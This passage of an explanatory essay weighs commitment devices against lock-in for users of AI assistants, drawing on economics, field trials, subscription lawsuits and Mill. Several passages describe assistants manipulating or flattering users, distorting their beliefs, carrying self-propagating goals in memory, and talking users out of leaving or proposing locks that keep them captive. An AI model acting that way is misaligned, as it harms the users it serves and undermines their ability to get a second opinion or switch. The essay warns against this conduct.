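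The import could easily do as much damage as the example assumes. When reporters had Gemini and Claude join Brooks's conversation partway through, both went along with it, and Gemini's import tool now lets any user set up much the same situation by continuing an old chat. Summaries have a different problem, because the old assistant writes them. A user who suspects that assistant of distorting their picture of themselves is relying on it to describe them to the new one. Anthropic's prompt also has the old assistant list the user's standing instructions and past corrections, in the user's own words where possible. If the user once told the old assistant to stop doubting a theory, the new one may receive that instruction too.

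Stored notes can also contain an AI system's own goals. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) found that these goals can influence later sessions and even other models.

### What to carry over and what to leave

A user who suspects manipulation should download the chats and store them somewhere safe, outside any assistant, before deleting anything. OpenAI cannot restore a deleted chat, and the record may later help a friend, a doctor or a regulator understand what happened.

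The next step is a second opinion from an assistant that knows nothing of the story. In ChatGPT this means an unpersonalised temporary chat, which the user must select before the conversation begins, according to OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*. The question should be short and neutral, like the one that finally worked for Brooks. Pasting in the old transcript brings back its framing, and in a normal chat the pasted text may also be stored in the new assistant's memory. Words like "remember" in pasted text raised the share of attributes stored from 39.8% to 65.1% in Copilot and from 31.3% to 47.0% in Claude.

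When a user switches assistants, writing a new profile by hand is safer than asking the old assistant for one. The profile can include facts the user could check without any assistant, such as allergies, the software they use, deadlines and the language they want replies in. They can also bring finished work, after someone else has checked anything important.

The user should leave behind the old assistant's judgments of their talents, their motives and the people close to them. They should also leave behind any theories the two developed together, any named persona, and any instruction to agree, encourage or stop questioning. If some of these entries are true, the new assistant can reach the same view from evidence the user gives it, and the user loses little by waiting.

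Warning signs are worth keeping in the new profile, since they made GPT-5.2 and Claude more careful with Lee. Someone who has been through an episode like Brooks's could write, for instance, that they once came to believe in a false discovery after long chats and want to hear objections early.

Commitments are harder to sort because the old assistant may have suggested or shaped some of them, and moving those may prolong its influence. A commitment the user made before using the assistant is probably their own. The bettor wanted to stop losing money before asking any assistant for help, so that resolution should move to the new assistant, restated in the bettor's own words.

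The user should wait until then to delete the old memory and chats. Archiving a chat leaves it in the account, and OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT* warns that disconnecting an app does not remove its data from conversations that already used it. Anyone who plans to keep using the old assistant should test the deletion with specific questions, since a general one can miss most of what remains, and repeat the test after a month. If deleted information still appears in the assistant's answers, closing the account is safer.

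## What a hard-to-escape commitment gains and what it costs

A bettor who restates the promise to a new assistant can still delete that assistant on Saturday night. To make the promise hold, someone has to block or penalize the ways of leaving, and each method misses some of them.

### Five designs and the exits they close

| Design | What it means for the bettor | Ways of leaving it closes | What stays open |
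|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed cancellation | A request for release starts a wait of, say, two weeks | New conversations, deletion and reset, if the refusal covers the whole account during the wait | Switching |
| Forfeited money | A bet, or an attempt to leave, costs a deposit | None outright, but each exit the enforcer can detect becomes more expensive | Every exit, for someone who will pay or can hide it |
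| Undeletable memory of the promise | The provider stores the promise where the user cannot edit it | Deletion and reset, and new conversations if every chat loads the promise | Switching |
| A third person's approval | A friend or relative must agree to any change | Whatever the friend's approval or passcode guards, such as deleting an app | Switching, unless the friend also controls which apps and sites will open |
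| Control of accounts and devices | The assistant blocks betting sites, payments or rival assistants | Switching, on the devices it controls | A borrowed phone |

Small apps already sell several kinds of hard-to-escape commitment. Solo Lock's *Support* page describes an "AI Judge" that grants no early release from a session of blocked apps. Users who want an emergency way out must choose a random delay or a charity forfeit when they start. With one sec, another app for limiting phone use, a friend sets the iPhone's Screen Time passcode and keeps it secret, so the user cannot delete apps without it. The friend does not need to know anything else.

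Commitment designs that cover switching to another assistant work by watching the user or controlling the user's devices and money. Stronger commitments therefore tend to give more power to whoever enforces them.

### Overlord, an app that enforces its users' goals

Overlord combines most of these designs. It is an AI agent that monitors a user's location, computer activity, health data and spending. It can block websites and apps, call or text the user, text the user's friends and charge the user money. Its makers want it to be "weasel-proof", and they aim it at people who already have friends manage their Screen Time passcodes. One sample rule requires a breathalyser video every night at 11pm. If the user doesn't send one, Overlord texts a friend to ask them to check for a relapse. Another rule charges the user $50 for any purchase from a dollar pizza shop. A bettor could presumably write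 the same rule for bookmakers and have the app block rival assistants too.

One way to quit Overlord is to switch off the Screen Time permission that lets it block apps on an iPhone. One of its sample rules charges $50 for doing this, so the user can still leave but has to pay. The subscription is also short, with one month of Overlord listed at $12.99 on the App Store page for Forfeit, an older app from the same company. Neither that page nor Overlord's launch post explains how to cancel a rule that is still running, or whether charges can continue after the subscription ends. Those details determine whether Overlord is a hard commitment or an expensive soft one, so they are worth asking about before handing over a bank card and a list of friends.

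The app also has to notice a lapse before it can punish one. Its founder explains the idea behind it in *Self-Control is now an Engineering Problem (We will have Personal AI Overlords)*, posted on the forum of Beeminder, a similar service. The founder rates the pull of a cigarette when sober at 1 out of 10 and the pain of losing $5 at 3, so a small penalty should be enough. A Beeminder user objected that Overlord wouldn't know about the cigarette. The founder's essay relies on the app inferring lapses. For example, a user who is trying to stop drinking, is in a bar at nine on a Friday and has just spent $9 is probably drinking. Another forum member suggested having the app message a colleague who expects proof, since most people would find it easier to do the task than to deceive someone they work with.

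This kind of inference improves with more data, so a user who wants reliable enforcement has a reason to reveal more. That information could also let the assistant do more harm if it turned out to be manipulative.

### Why a lock also stops good reasons

A binding commitment prevents lapses, but it also prevents changes of mind that the user would be right to make. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) gives the standard economic treatment of this trade-off, using a model of saving. A person divides a sum between spending now, $c$, and saving for later, $k$. Only the person knows $\theta$, which measures how badly they need money now. When planning ahead, they want to maximise the first expression below. On the day, present bias shrinks the value they place on saving by the factor $\beta$, and they maximise the second.

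$$\theta U(c) + W(k) \qquad\qquad \theta U(c) + \beta W(k)$$

$U$ and $W$ are the values of spending and saving. In this example, both are logarithmic, the person has 100 a month, and $\beta = 0.5$. In an ordinary month $\theta = 1$, but in one month out of ten something like a car repair raises it to 2.

| | Ordinary month | Month with a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Spending the person would plan in advance | 50 | 67 |
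| Spending the person wants on the day | 67 | 80 |

The figure 67 appears in both rows because the person would spend that much in an ordinary month if they gave in to temptation, and should spend that much in an emergency. An assistant that sees only the request therefore cannot tell which situation it is facing. If it could check the facts, for instance by looking at the garage bill, it could allow 67 in an emergency and 50 otherwise. Amador and colleagues point out that the trade-off would then vanish. When it can't check, the best rule in this example is a monthly cap of about 52. That is nearly right nine times in ten, but leaves the person about 14 short when the car breaks down.

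When temptation is milder, the person can keep some choice. With $\beta = 0.8$, the assistant can offer only two options, 50 or 67. In an ordinary month the person will pick 50, because the temptation is too mild to make them take 67 now. In an emergency they will pick 67, and nobody has to verify that the emergency is real.

Amador and colleagues show that when needs vary continuously and their distribution meets a certain condition, the best commitment device is a minimum level of saving with complete freedom above it. The minimum rises as temptation gets stronger. It helps because some requests to spend exceed what any real need could justify. In the example, nobody planning ahead would choose to spend 80, so allowing it can only serve temptation.

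By the same reasoning, the model supports a strict lock on betting. The bettor has probably learned nothing new about betting by week three, so a total ban gives up very little useful flexibility. The model gives much less support to a lock on the assistant, which gives up much more flexibility because a better rival, a higher price or a run of bad advice could each make it sensible to leave.

The theory is less settled on forfeits. Economists call a penalty that simply destroys value "money burning", and the 2006 paper found no use for it in the simplest cases. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, corrected two of its results. They showed that money burning can belong in the best contract even when there are only two levels of need, and that it can fall on the person whose need is most urgent. The penalty can work as proof of need, because someone with a real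 emergency will accept a loss that someone who is only tempted may not.

Forfeit users stake a penalty on a task and send in evidence that they did it. Those who fail can appeal to a human reviewer if circumstances prevented them from finishing. The strictest setting, hard mode, allows no appeals. Users who choose it get a firmer commitment but lose the chance to have a good excuse accepted.

### What happened when people bound themselves

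Many people who want a commitment device are wrong about what it will do for them. In *Appointments*, Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with 1,232 men at high risk of HIV, recruited in bars and nightclubs in Zomba, Malawi. HIV testing was free and there was usually no queue. The researchers offered one group a financial commitment device. These men could leave half of their participation payment at the clinic, about $1.38 or roughly 80% of a day's average income, and collect it if they came in within the study period. A second group could book an appointment, with a reminder call two days before and no penalty for missing it. A third group was offered both, and a control group neither.

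Of all the men sampled, 51% wanted the commitment device. Of those who received it, 59% never went to a clinic and lost their money.

| Offer | Increase in HIV testing, from 11% in the control group |
|---|---|
| Commitment device | 8 percentage points |
| Appointment | 16 percentage points |
| Both | 18 percentage points |

The device raised testing by 11 to 13 percentage points among the men who wanted it. With 59% losing their stakes, about five men lost money for each additional man tested, or roughly $7 in lost stakes per additional test. About 6% of tests in the control group were positive, and at that rate the men lost something like $110 for each extra infection found. That is cheap for a diagnosis that can save a life, but the men who paid were the ones who didn't get tested. The $110 figure is also very rough, since only 13 men in the whole experiment tested positive.

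The result holds in more than one city. In the earlier health studies that Derksen and colleagues reviewed, an average of 65% of people lost the money they had staked on their own behaviour. *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices* (Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the Malawi trial, also reports that most men who took the hard commitment lost their investment.

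Forfeit, by contrast, advertises a 94% success rate on more than 75,000 forfeits. That rate is per task, with about four tasks per user, and some tasks need no evidence beyond the user's word. There is no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the tasks people would have done anyway. This matters because a device with a high success rate may have changed nothing, while the one in the Malawi trial helped despite a low rate.

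Savings are the clearest case in which binding helped. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered customers an account that locked their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Customers who received the offer saved substantially more. Part of the difference from Malawi may lie in what people lost by failing. A saver who stopped paying in eventually got the money back, whereas the men who missed the clinic got nothing. The bank also enforced its own rule on money it already held, and did not have to detect lapses.

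A less strict arrangement can work better than a stricter one. Among men who had wanted the commitment device, an appointment alone raised testing by nearly 20 points, much more than the device did for similar men. Derksen and colleagues credit two things in particular. The appointment reminded men who would have forgotten. In the control group, testing had almost stopped two weeks after recruitment, while men with appointments kept coming for much longer. The men also knew that a member of staff was expecting them and that staying away would waste that person's time.

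An assistant can easily copy the reminder. It could book the bettor a session with a gambling counsellor for when the match starts and call two days before, while leaving the bettor free to back out. The social pressure is harder to copy, because missing a check-in with a chatbot doesn't waste anyone's time. One clinic visit is also a much smaller commitment than six months without betting.

### What a bad assistant adds to the bill

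The economic model and the trials assume that whoever holds the lock is neutral. A clinic in Zomba has no interest in keeping its visitors, and a bank account can't flatter its holder. A lock held by an assistant also harms any user who needs to get away from the assistant and can't.

The figures in this example are invented to show how the gains and costs fit together. Over six months, a user has a 50% chance of a lapse that would cost $500. A broad lock closes every exit, including switching to another assistant, and prevents 40% of lapses. It also blocks justified changes of mind, which costs $30 on average. The assistant has a 2% chance of being bad, meaning manipulative or misaligned, and a user trapped with a bad assistant loses $5,000. A narrow lock covers only betting and leaves switching open. It prevents 25% of lapses, but a user with a bad assistant loses only $500 before getting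 out.

| | Broad lock | Narrow lock |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from prevented lapses | 50% × 40% × $500 = $100 | 50% × 25% × $500 = $62.50 |
| Cost of blocking justified changes | $30 | $30 |
| Expected harm from a bad assistant | 2% × $5,000 = $100 | 2% × $500 = $10 |
| Net result | Loses $30 | Gains $22.50 |

Without the risk of a bad assistant, the broad lock would be better, gaining $70 against the narrow lock's $32.50. The broad lock breaks even when the chance of a bad assistant is 1.4%, because 1.4% of $5,000 is $70. It beats the narrow lock only when that chance is below about 0.8%.

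Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter.

| Changed assumption | Broad lock | Narrow lock |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$30 | +$22.50 |
| Chance of a bad assistant is 0.5% | +$45 | +$30 |
| Being trapped costs $1,000 | +$50 | +$22.50 |
| A lapse costs $2,000 | +$270 | +$210 |
| Blocked changes of mind cost $60 | −$60 | −$7.50 |
| The narrow lock prevents only 10% of lapses | −$30 | −$15 |

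Which lock is better depends mostly on how likely and how harmful a bad assistant is, and on how much a lapse costs. The last row is a serious worry for the narrow lock, because the bettor may open a rival assistant whenever the first one refuses. If so, the 25% figure is too optimistic, and if the true figure is below 16%, the narrow lock isn't worth having.

The 40% for the broad lock may also be too high. In Malawi, the stake prevented perhaps a sixth of the failures among the men who took it. A lock that prevented the same share would gain about $42 here, barely more than the cost of blocking justified changes, and that doesn't count any harm from a bad assistant. But a stake is weaker than a lock, so the comparison probably understates what a lock could do.

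Nobody has measured the chance of a bad assistant in the form this calculation needs. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about one in 1,300. A user has many conversations in six months, which raises the risk per user, but a few users probably account for many of the bad conversations, most of which surely cost far less than $5,000. This evidence is compatible with a chance of either 0.5% or 2%.

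### When the harm of addiction is large

A defender of binding can accept the arithmetic but reject the inputs. Most assistants from large providers are probably not out to harm anyone, and a gambling addiction can cost a person far more than $500. Someone about to bet the rent money may need protection from gambling more than from manipulation by a chatbot. Even with a 2% chance of a bad assistant, the broad lock does better than the narrow one once a lapse costs more than $1,200.

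This is a good argument for a strong lock on gambling, but a weaker one for a strong lock on the assistant, because the bettor can use Gamstop with any assistant. A lock on the assistant adds protection where Gamstop doesn't reach, mainly against the unlicensed sites that chatbots will recommend. That could be valuable to a person in serious trouble, but the $500 or $2,000 in the calculation should then cover only the lapses that Gamstop would miss.

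There is also some doubt about how well an app's penalties work on addiction. Overlord's founder excludes genuine addictions from the argument about small penalties. One reply on the Beeminder forum warns that punishing a lack of self-control is likely to increase suffering, since people leave addictions by finding better alternatives and human company. Trials are more encouraging. Derksen and colleagues cite studies in which financial commitments led to healthier behaviour in smokers and drinkers. A person with an addiction may well benefit from a stake, but is also more likely than most people to lose it.

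### One assistant in three roles

In the *Odyssey*, Circe suggests tying Odysseus to the mast, Odysseus sets the terms and his crew hold him to them. A single AI assistant can propose a commitment, set its terms, judge whether the user has kept it and enforce the penalty. A user who objects to any of this has to take the objection to that same assistant.

Canopy's *AI Ally* comes fairly close. Canopy filters pornography, and people often use it with an accountability partner, who must approve any loosening of the filter. The partner can be a person or AI Ally, a program that discusses the request with the user and decides based on the goals the user set at the start. According to Canopy's *What Is AI Ally?*, the program can apply approved changes itself and may draw on what the user has told it before. AI Ally therefore fills two of the three roles, judge and enforcer, while the user sets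 the goals.

Users who want to leave AI Ally also have to discuss it with AI Ally itself. Canopy describes removal as "a conversation, not a toggle", and a user who would prefer a human partner must first ask AI Ally for release. Removing a human partner requires that person's approval, as Canopy's *How to Remove an Accountability Partner* explains, but the user can turn to Canopy's support staff if the partner doesn't respond. AI Ally's design makes sense for its purpose, since a switch that users could flip in a moment of temptation would do little to protect them.

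Such a conversation can go wrong in two ways. A sycophantic assistant will give in to a fluent excuse, so the commitment fails when the user most needs it. An assistant whose training has made it good at keeping users may talk them out of leaving when they have good reason to go. The second error is harder to catch, because an enforcer built to expect excuses has reason to treat every complaint as one. A manipulated user would write "I want to stop because you are making me worse", but so would a clever bettor at kick-off. This is the same problem as the two 67s, except that the assistant judging the complaint is also a party to the dispute.

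Users can also be penalized by mistake. Suppose an AI checks a daily photo and wrongly rejects 2% of genuine ones. Over 180 days, a user who never lapses would face three or four undeserved penalties. If the same system reviews the appeals, it may well repeat its error, which is a good reason for Forfeit to send appeals to a person. A provider that keeps the penalties would also profit from these mistakes.

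Proposing the commitment may be the most dangerous of the three roles, because a bad assistant has more reason than a good one to suggest a lock on leaving. With the invented figures, the broad lock gains $20 if only 1% of assistants are bad. But if a bad assistant is three times as likely as a good one to propose the lock, about 2.9% of the users who receive the proposal have a bad assistant, and those who accept it lose $77 on average. The same lock would have been worth having if the user had thought of it, or if a doctor with no stake in which assistant they use had suggested it.

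## How a commitment feature can become a way to keep customers

An assistant that never manipulates anyone in conversation can still come with a lock that is a bad deal for the user. Its provider has a commercial reason to sell one, because people who overestimate their self-control are profitable customers. Economists learned how this works by studying gyms and other businesses that charge by the month.

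### How a firm earns more from overconfidence

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004), in *Contract Design and Self-control*, worked out which contract earns a firm the most from customers who have present bias and underestimate it. These customers discount later rewards by the factor $\beta$ introduced earlier, but expect to use a larger factor, $\hat\beta$. Take a gym visit that costs effort $c$ on the day and a price $p$ at the door, and brings a benefit $b$ later. With no other discounting,

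$$\text{the member expects to go if } c \le \hat\beta b - p, \qquad \text{but goes only if } c \le \beta b - p$$

Suppose a gym member has ten chances a month to go. Each visit brings a later benefit worth $10, and the effort of going is equally likely to feel like losing any amount from $0 to $10. On the day, the member counts only half the benefit, so $\beta = 0.5$. Each visit costs the gym $2. The gym has no rival, charges nothing per visit and sets the highest monthly fee members will pay.

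| | Member who knows their own weakness | Member who expects to have none |
|---|---|---|
| Visits expected | 5 | 10 |
| Visits made | 5 | 5 |
| Monthly fee they will pay | $37.50 | $50 |
| What the visits are worth to them | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| Gym's profit | $27.50 | $40 |

Both members have the same kind of contract and go equally often. For the self-aware member, free entry works as a commitment device, because a charge at the door would keep them home on some days they had planned to go. The overconfident member pays $12.50 a month for visits they never make. The fee is the only part of the contract that shows which of the two the gym is serving.

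Free entry is also more profitable for the gym. If it charged $2 a visit to cover its costs, its profit would fall to $19.50 from the self-aware member and $32 from the overconfident one. DellaVigna and Malmendier show more generally that firms price goods with effort now and benefits later below the cost of providing them, and goods with pleasure now and costs later, such as credit card borrowing, above it. For both kinds, firms add switching costs and delay some of the fees. These predictions match contracts in seven industries, including gambling. In the model, present bias makes customers worse off only if they underestimate it.

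Switching costs keep overconfident people subscribed because they also expect to cancel on time. Suppose a membership costs $70 a month, or about $2.33 a day, and the hassle of cancelling is equivalent to losing $10. Cancelling tomorrow would cost $12.33 including another day's fee, but with $\beta = 0.5$ future costs feel half as large, so waiting feels like $6.17 and the member puts it off. The comparison is the same the next day, so the member keeps waiting. If the hassle were equivalent to only $2, waiting would feel like $2.17, and the member would cancel today. A fairly small obstacle can therefore cause a long delay.

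### What people paid for gyms and subscriptions

The gym in the example has real counterparts. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) combined contract and attendance records from three American health clubs. Members on a monthly contract of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. They each missed out on about $600 in savings over their membership.

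Some of these members may have chosen the flat fee to push themselves to go, as the self-aware member does, but that doesn't explain why they were slow to quit. Just over two full months typically passed between a monthly member's last visit and the end of the contract. Monthly members were also 17% more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year, although they paid extra for the right to cancel at any time. The monthly contract renewed automatically until the member cancelled, whereas the annual one expired. DellaVigna and Malmendier consider the leading explanation to be members' overconfidence about their future self-control or efficiency.

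Automatic renewal also makes money for sellers when the product has little to do with self-control. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used records from a large payment card network to study ten subscription services. When a bank replaces an expired or lost card, the subscriber has to give the new details or the service stops. Cancellations rose sharply in the months when cards were replaced, which suggests many people had been paying for something they wouldn't have chosen again. Einav and colleagues estimate that obstacles to cancelling roughly double sellers' revenue on average.

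That estimate holds the number of initial subscribers fixed, but sellers would recover some of the money if easier cancelling persuaded more people to sign up. The effect also varies widely between services. In an earlier version of the paper (2023), where inattention was the only explanation, the increase ranged from 14% to more than 200%. People who had taken cash advances on their cards were less attentive than others, and a bettor who is short of money may well be in that group.

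In *Discussion*, a commentary on the study, Strulov-Shlain accepts that much of the revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers, but finds it unclear how much harm this does. He says the right remedy depends on why they don't cancel. A cancel button helps someone who finds the process tiresome, but someone who has forgotten the subscription needs a reminder or a contract that ends by itself.

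### Amazon and Adobe

In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon over Prime, its subscription for fast delivery and video. The agency alleged that Amazon had enrolled tens of millions of people without their consent and made it hard to leave. According to the complaint, the online cancellation process, which Amazon staff called "Iliad", took four pages and six clicks, with offers and warnings along the way.

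Amazon settled in September 2025, a few days into a jury trial. Fortune (2025) reports a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for about 35 million customers. Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and says it works hard to make joining and cancelling simple. By September 2026 it had refunded more than $845 million, according to the FTC. A revised order has since raised the maximum refund per customer from $51 to $200, and Amazon must send the payments automatically until April 2027. To qualify, a customer must have used no more than 20 Prime benefits in any 12-month period after joining, so these customers, like the gym members, were paying for something they hardly used.

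The case against Adobe, which makes Photoshop, comes closer to a commitment feature because it involved a one-year commitment. Adobe's default plan, "Annual, Paid Monthly", looked like a monthly subscription but carried a fee for leaving early. In its 2024 complaint, the US government alleged that Adobe disclosed the fee clearly only when people tried to cancel. It also accused Adobe of discouraging them from leaving with extra steps, delays and unsolicited offers.

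Adobe settled in March 2026 while denying wrongdoing. The Justice Department's *Adobe Agrees to $150 Million Settlement and Injunction to Resolve Alleged Violations* sets out the terms: a $75 million penalty, $75 million in free services for customers, clear disclosure of the early cancellation fee before anyone signs up, and an easy way to cancel. But Adobe can still charge the fee. Thacker (2026) puts it at half of the year's remaining payments, so someone who leaves a $60-a-month plan after four months would owe $240.

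The government punished Adobe for hiding the commitment, so an AI provider that openly offered a six-month commitment with a fee for leaving would avoid that fault. It would also have an excuse that Adobe lacked, because it could say the user had asked to be held to something.

### The rules on cancelling

The United States has no general federal rule that cancelling must be as easy as signing up. The FTC adopted one in 2024, known as "click to cancel", but a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* explains that the ruling brought back a 1973 version, which covers only a narrow type of plan. In March 2026 the FTC started again by requesting comments. According to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026), the agency included no draft text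 and asked whether a new rule was necessary. It does not seem to have published a draft since.

Companies still have to follow older law. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which the government used against Amazon and Adobe, requires clear terms and a simple way to stop the charges. Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) counts about 30 states with their own laws on automatic renewal. New York City has gone further since 1 October 2026 by requiring companies there to make a subscription as easy to cancel as it was to start, according to Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett (2026), in *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*.

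Cancellation rules differ across Europe. According to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*, Germany requires an online cancellation button that works without logging in, while France and the Netherlands let people cancel through the same channel they used to subscribe. Freshfields' *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act* cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of consumers said a website or app's design had made cancelling very difficult. In a separate public consultation, 62% had seen an inactive subscription renew without a reminder.

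On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a common set of rules. It includes a termination button for every online subscription, cancellation in a few clicks and reminders before renewal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). A free trial could become a paid plan only if the customer actively accepted (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid subscription*). The proposal would also ban interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

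None of this is law yet. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect people well where AI agents are involved.

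A termination button would stop the bettor's payments to an assistant but might not affect a deposit or a separately agreed block on rival apps. These rules deal with subscriptions that customers regret, and their drafters probably weren't thinking of customers who ask a company to make leaving hard.

### Memory as a reason to stay

Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, and the law scholar Kevin Frazier argue in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Are Charting a Path to Lock Users in for Life* (2025) that AI providers already have a less visible way to keep customers, through what an assistant remembers. The more it remembers, the better it fits its user, and the more the user loses by switching, even to a better product. Skrmetti and Frazier quote Microsoft's ambition to build "a lasting, meaningful, trusted relationship" with users, and want state laws that guarantee that users can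 move freely between models.

Providers themselves describe memory as a service. OpenAI's account of "dreaming" is one example.

ChatGPT builds its memory from past chats in the background, and OpenAI says the purpose is to provide fresher and more relevant context. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has pitched memory as the start of an AI that gets to know a person over a whole lifetime, Quartz (2026) reports. Kantrowitz (2025), the journalist who interviewed Altman in December 2025, gives a commercial reading in *I Spoke With Sam Altman*, calling memory OpenAI's "real moat" (Kantrowitz's phrase, not Altman's), meaning an advantage that keeps competitors out. A memory that users find helpful will also tend to keep them as customers, whatever the provider intends.

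The barrier has proved weaker than Skrmetti and Frazier feared. Google and Anthropic have since built tools that import memory from other assistants, because a company trying to win customers gains when switching is easy. ChatGPT also lost market share after it began drawing on past chats in April 2025, though memory may have slowed the decline.

A commitment feature could make switching hard again, because an import tool copies only information. It can't transfer a deposit or a prepaid term, or lift a block on rival apps. In the earlier example, importing memory cut the cost of switching from 3 to 1, and a deposit worth 8 would raise it to 9.

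A provider earns more when a commitment keeps subscribers from leaving. Suppose an assistant costs $20 a month and normally loses 10% of its subscribers each month. Over six months, the provider collects an average of about $94 from each person who signs up. If a six-month commitment keeps everyone subscribed, the provider collects $120 from each. It collects the extra $26 whether or not the bettor stops betting.

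### What providers have and have not done

There is no known case of an AI provider using a self-control feature as cover for keeping customers. The evidence shows only that the separate practices exist. Gyms have profited from members who overestimated their attendance, regulators have acted against companies that obstructed cancelling, and some companion apps send pleading messages when users say goodbye. The claim that an AI provider will combine these practices is a prediction. Strict exit terms at a company such as Canopy are not evidence for it, because Canopy's filter wouldn't work without them.

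There are reasons to doubt the prediction. Many people use assistants without paying, so locking them in would keep their attention but bring in no fees. A large provider would also risk its reputation for a feature that perhaps few customers want. Lock-in seems more likely with small apps that sell little except commitment, and with any provider that is losing subscribers and needs a way to keep them.

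### Telling a commitment from a retention device

Suppose the bettor receives one of two offers, both advertised as six months of help with gambling for $20 a month. The answers to five questions distinguish the two offers.

| Question | Honest version | Self-serving version |
|---|---|---|
| Does it block the temptation or the rival? | Refuses help with betting and blocks betting sites | Blocks rival assistants but leaves betting sites open |
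| Who gains if the user fails? | A $50 penalty goes to a charity | The provider keeps the $50 |
| Does payment continue after the goal lapses? | The bettor can stop paying at any time, and the lock ends after six months | The bettor must pay for six months, and the plan then renews itself |
| Can the promise move with the user? | The bettor can copy it and give it to another assistant | It stays in a memory that the bettor cannot export |
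| Was it the user's idea? | The bettor asked for it | The assistant proposed it when the bettor tried to cancel |

In the self-serving version, a bettor who lapses twice pays the provider $220, while someone who never bets pays $120. If the bettor then forgets to stop the renewal, the provider collects another $120. In the honest version, the provider earns nothing from a lapse.

Who receives the penalty matters because failure is common. Most of the men who staked money on a clinic visit in Malawi lost it. John's *When Commitment Fails* reports that more than half of the savers in the Philippines who chose their own penalty for missing deposits went on to default. A provider that keeps the penalties could expect a steady income from them and would have little reason to help users set goals they can meet.

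A block on rivals is harder to judge, since the bettor could ask another assistant for help with a bet. But blocking betting sites and payments to bookmakers deals with much of that danger and leaves the rival available for everything else. Blocking the rival altogether also removes the kind of second opinion that ended Brooks's delusion. If a provider blocks other assistants but does nothing about betting sites, its stated reason is hard to believe.

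Customers can easily check payment terms before signing up. In the gym records, people stayed longer on contracts that renewed automatically than on those with a fixed year, which is a reason to prefer a plan that ends unless the customer renews it. A provider may have a fair reason to charge throughout the six months if the lock costs money to run, for instance because people review appeals. It no longer has that reason once the bettor has switched the lock off.

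The promise is only a sentence or two, so there is rarely a technical reason to stop the bettor from moving it to another provider. But another provider can't take over a deposit it doesn't hold. An honest provider could return the deposit when the bettor shows that the promise is in force elsewhere, such as through a Gamstop registration.

Who suggested the lock is the weakest of the five signs. An assistant should mention Gamstop when a user reports heavy losses, and a user can sincerely ask for a lock that the assistant has been hinting at for weeks. Timing is a stronger sign. A lock that the assistant suggests after heavy losses could be good advice, but one that appears on the cancellation page is probably there to stop the user from leaving.

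An offer can also fail these tests without anyone planning it, as when a team copies automatic renewal from the company's other plans or stores the promise wherever its software keeps memory. The bettor loses just as much money either way. Even a lock that passes all five tests can be a poor purchase for someone who, like the overconfident gym member, pays for six months of restraint and uses three weeks.

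## Which limits on leaving a user may reasonably accept

Even a commitment with fair payment terms can take away more freedom than a user should give up. Philosophers have long argued over whether a competent adult may give up the ability to leave an arrangement at all. The best-known argument against allowing this comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which otherwise defends people's right to run their own lives.

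### Mill's argument about slavery

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill defends the legal rule that nobody can sell themselves into slavery, writing that "it is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom". He argues that society should normally leave voluntary choices alone, partly because a choice is evidence that the person finds its result desirable, or at least bearable. People who sell themselves make one free choice and give up all later ones, so their staying is no evidence that slavery suits them.

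Mill thought this reasoning applied far beyond slavery, but accepted that ordinary life constantly requires people to agree to particular limits. He thought people should generally keep their engagements, but doubted that any engagement, except those about money, should leave a person with no liberty at all to withdraw. He cited the Prussian thinker Wilhelm von Humboldt, who held that agreements involving personal relations or services should never bind anyone beyond a limited time. Mill found this too simple, because someone who encourages others to build their plans on a promise owes them something after breaking it.

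The slavery argument hardly applies to a six-month ban on betting. The bettor gives up one activity for a fixed time and keeps every other freedom, including the freedom to decide afterwards whether the ban was worth it. Mill's doubt about commitments that allow no withdrawal is harder to answer, since Gamstop users cannot end the ban before the chosen period is over. But Mill was discussing people who bind themselves to one another, where one may want to hold the other to a bad bargain, whereas Gamstop gains nothing from the bettor's promise. The people with a claim on the bettor, such as a family that needs the rent money, probably want the ban to stay in place.

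A promise to stay with one assistant for six months fits Mill's argument better, although it is trivial compared with slavery. During those months, the user's staying is no evidence that the assistant serves them well. Usually nobody has planned their life around the user staying, either, though the provider has counted on the revenue.

Mill's *On Liberty* holds that people should be free to gamble in private, but finds considerable force in the arguments against public gambling houses. Their keepers profit from encouraging people to play, and people arguably choose better without pressure from someone with a stake in the choice. Mill did not decide whether this justified punishing the keepers. An assistant that recommends that a user accept a limit on leaving has a similar conflict of interest.

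### Whether keeping exits open is paternalistic

Mill's conclusion about slavery seems to conflict with the rest of the book. If adults may decide what is good for them, stopping them from binding themselves overrides their judgment for their own good. The bettor may have thought harder about this promise than about most purchases. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in 1972 that in the slavery passage Mill accepts some paternalism to preserve a wider range of freedom for the person concerned.

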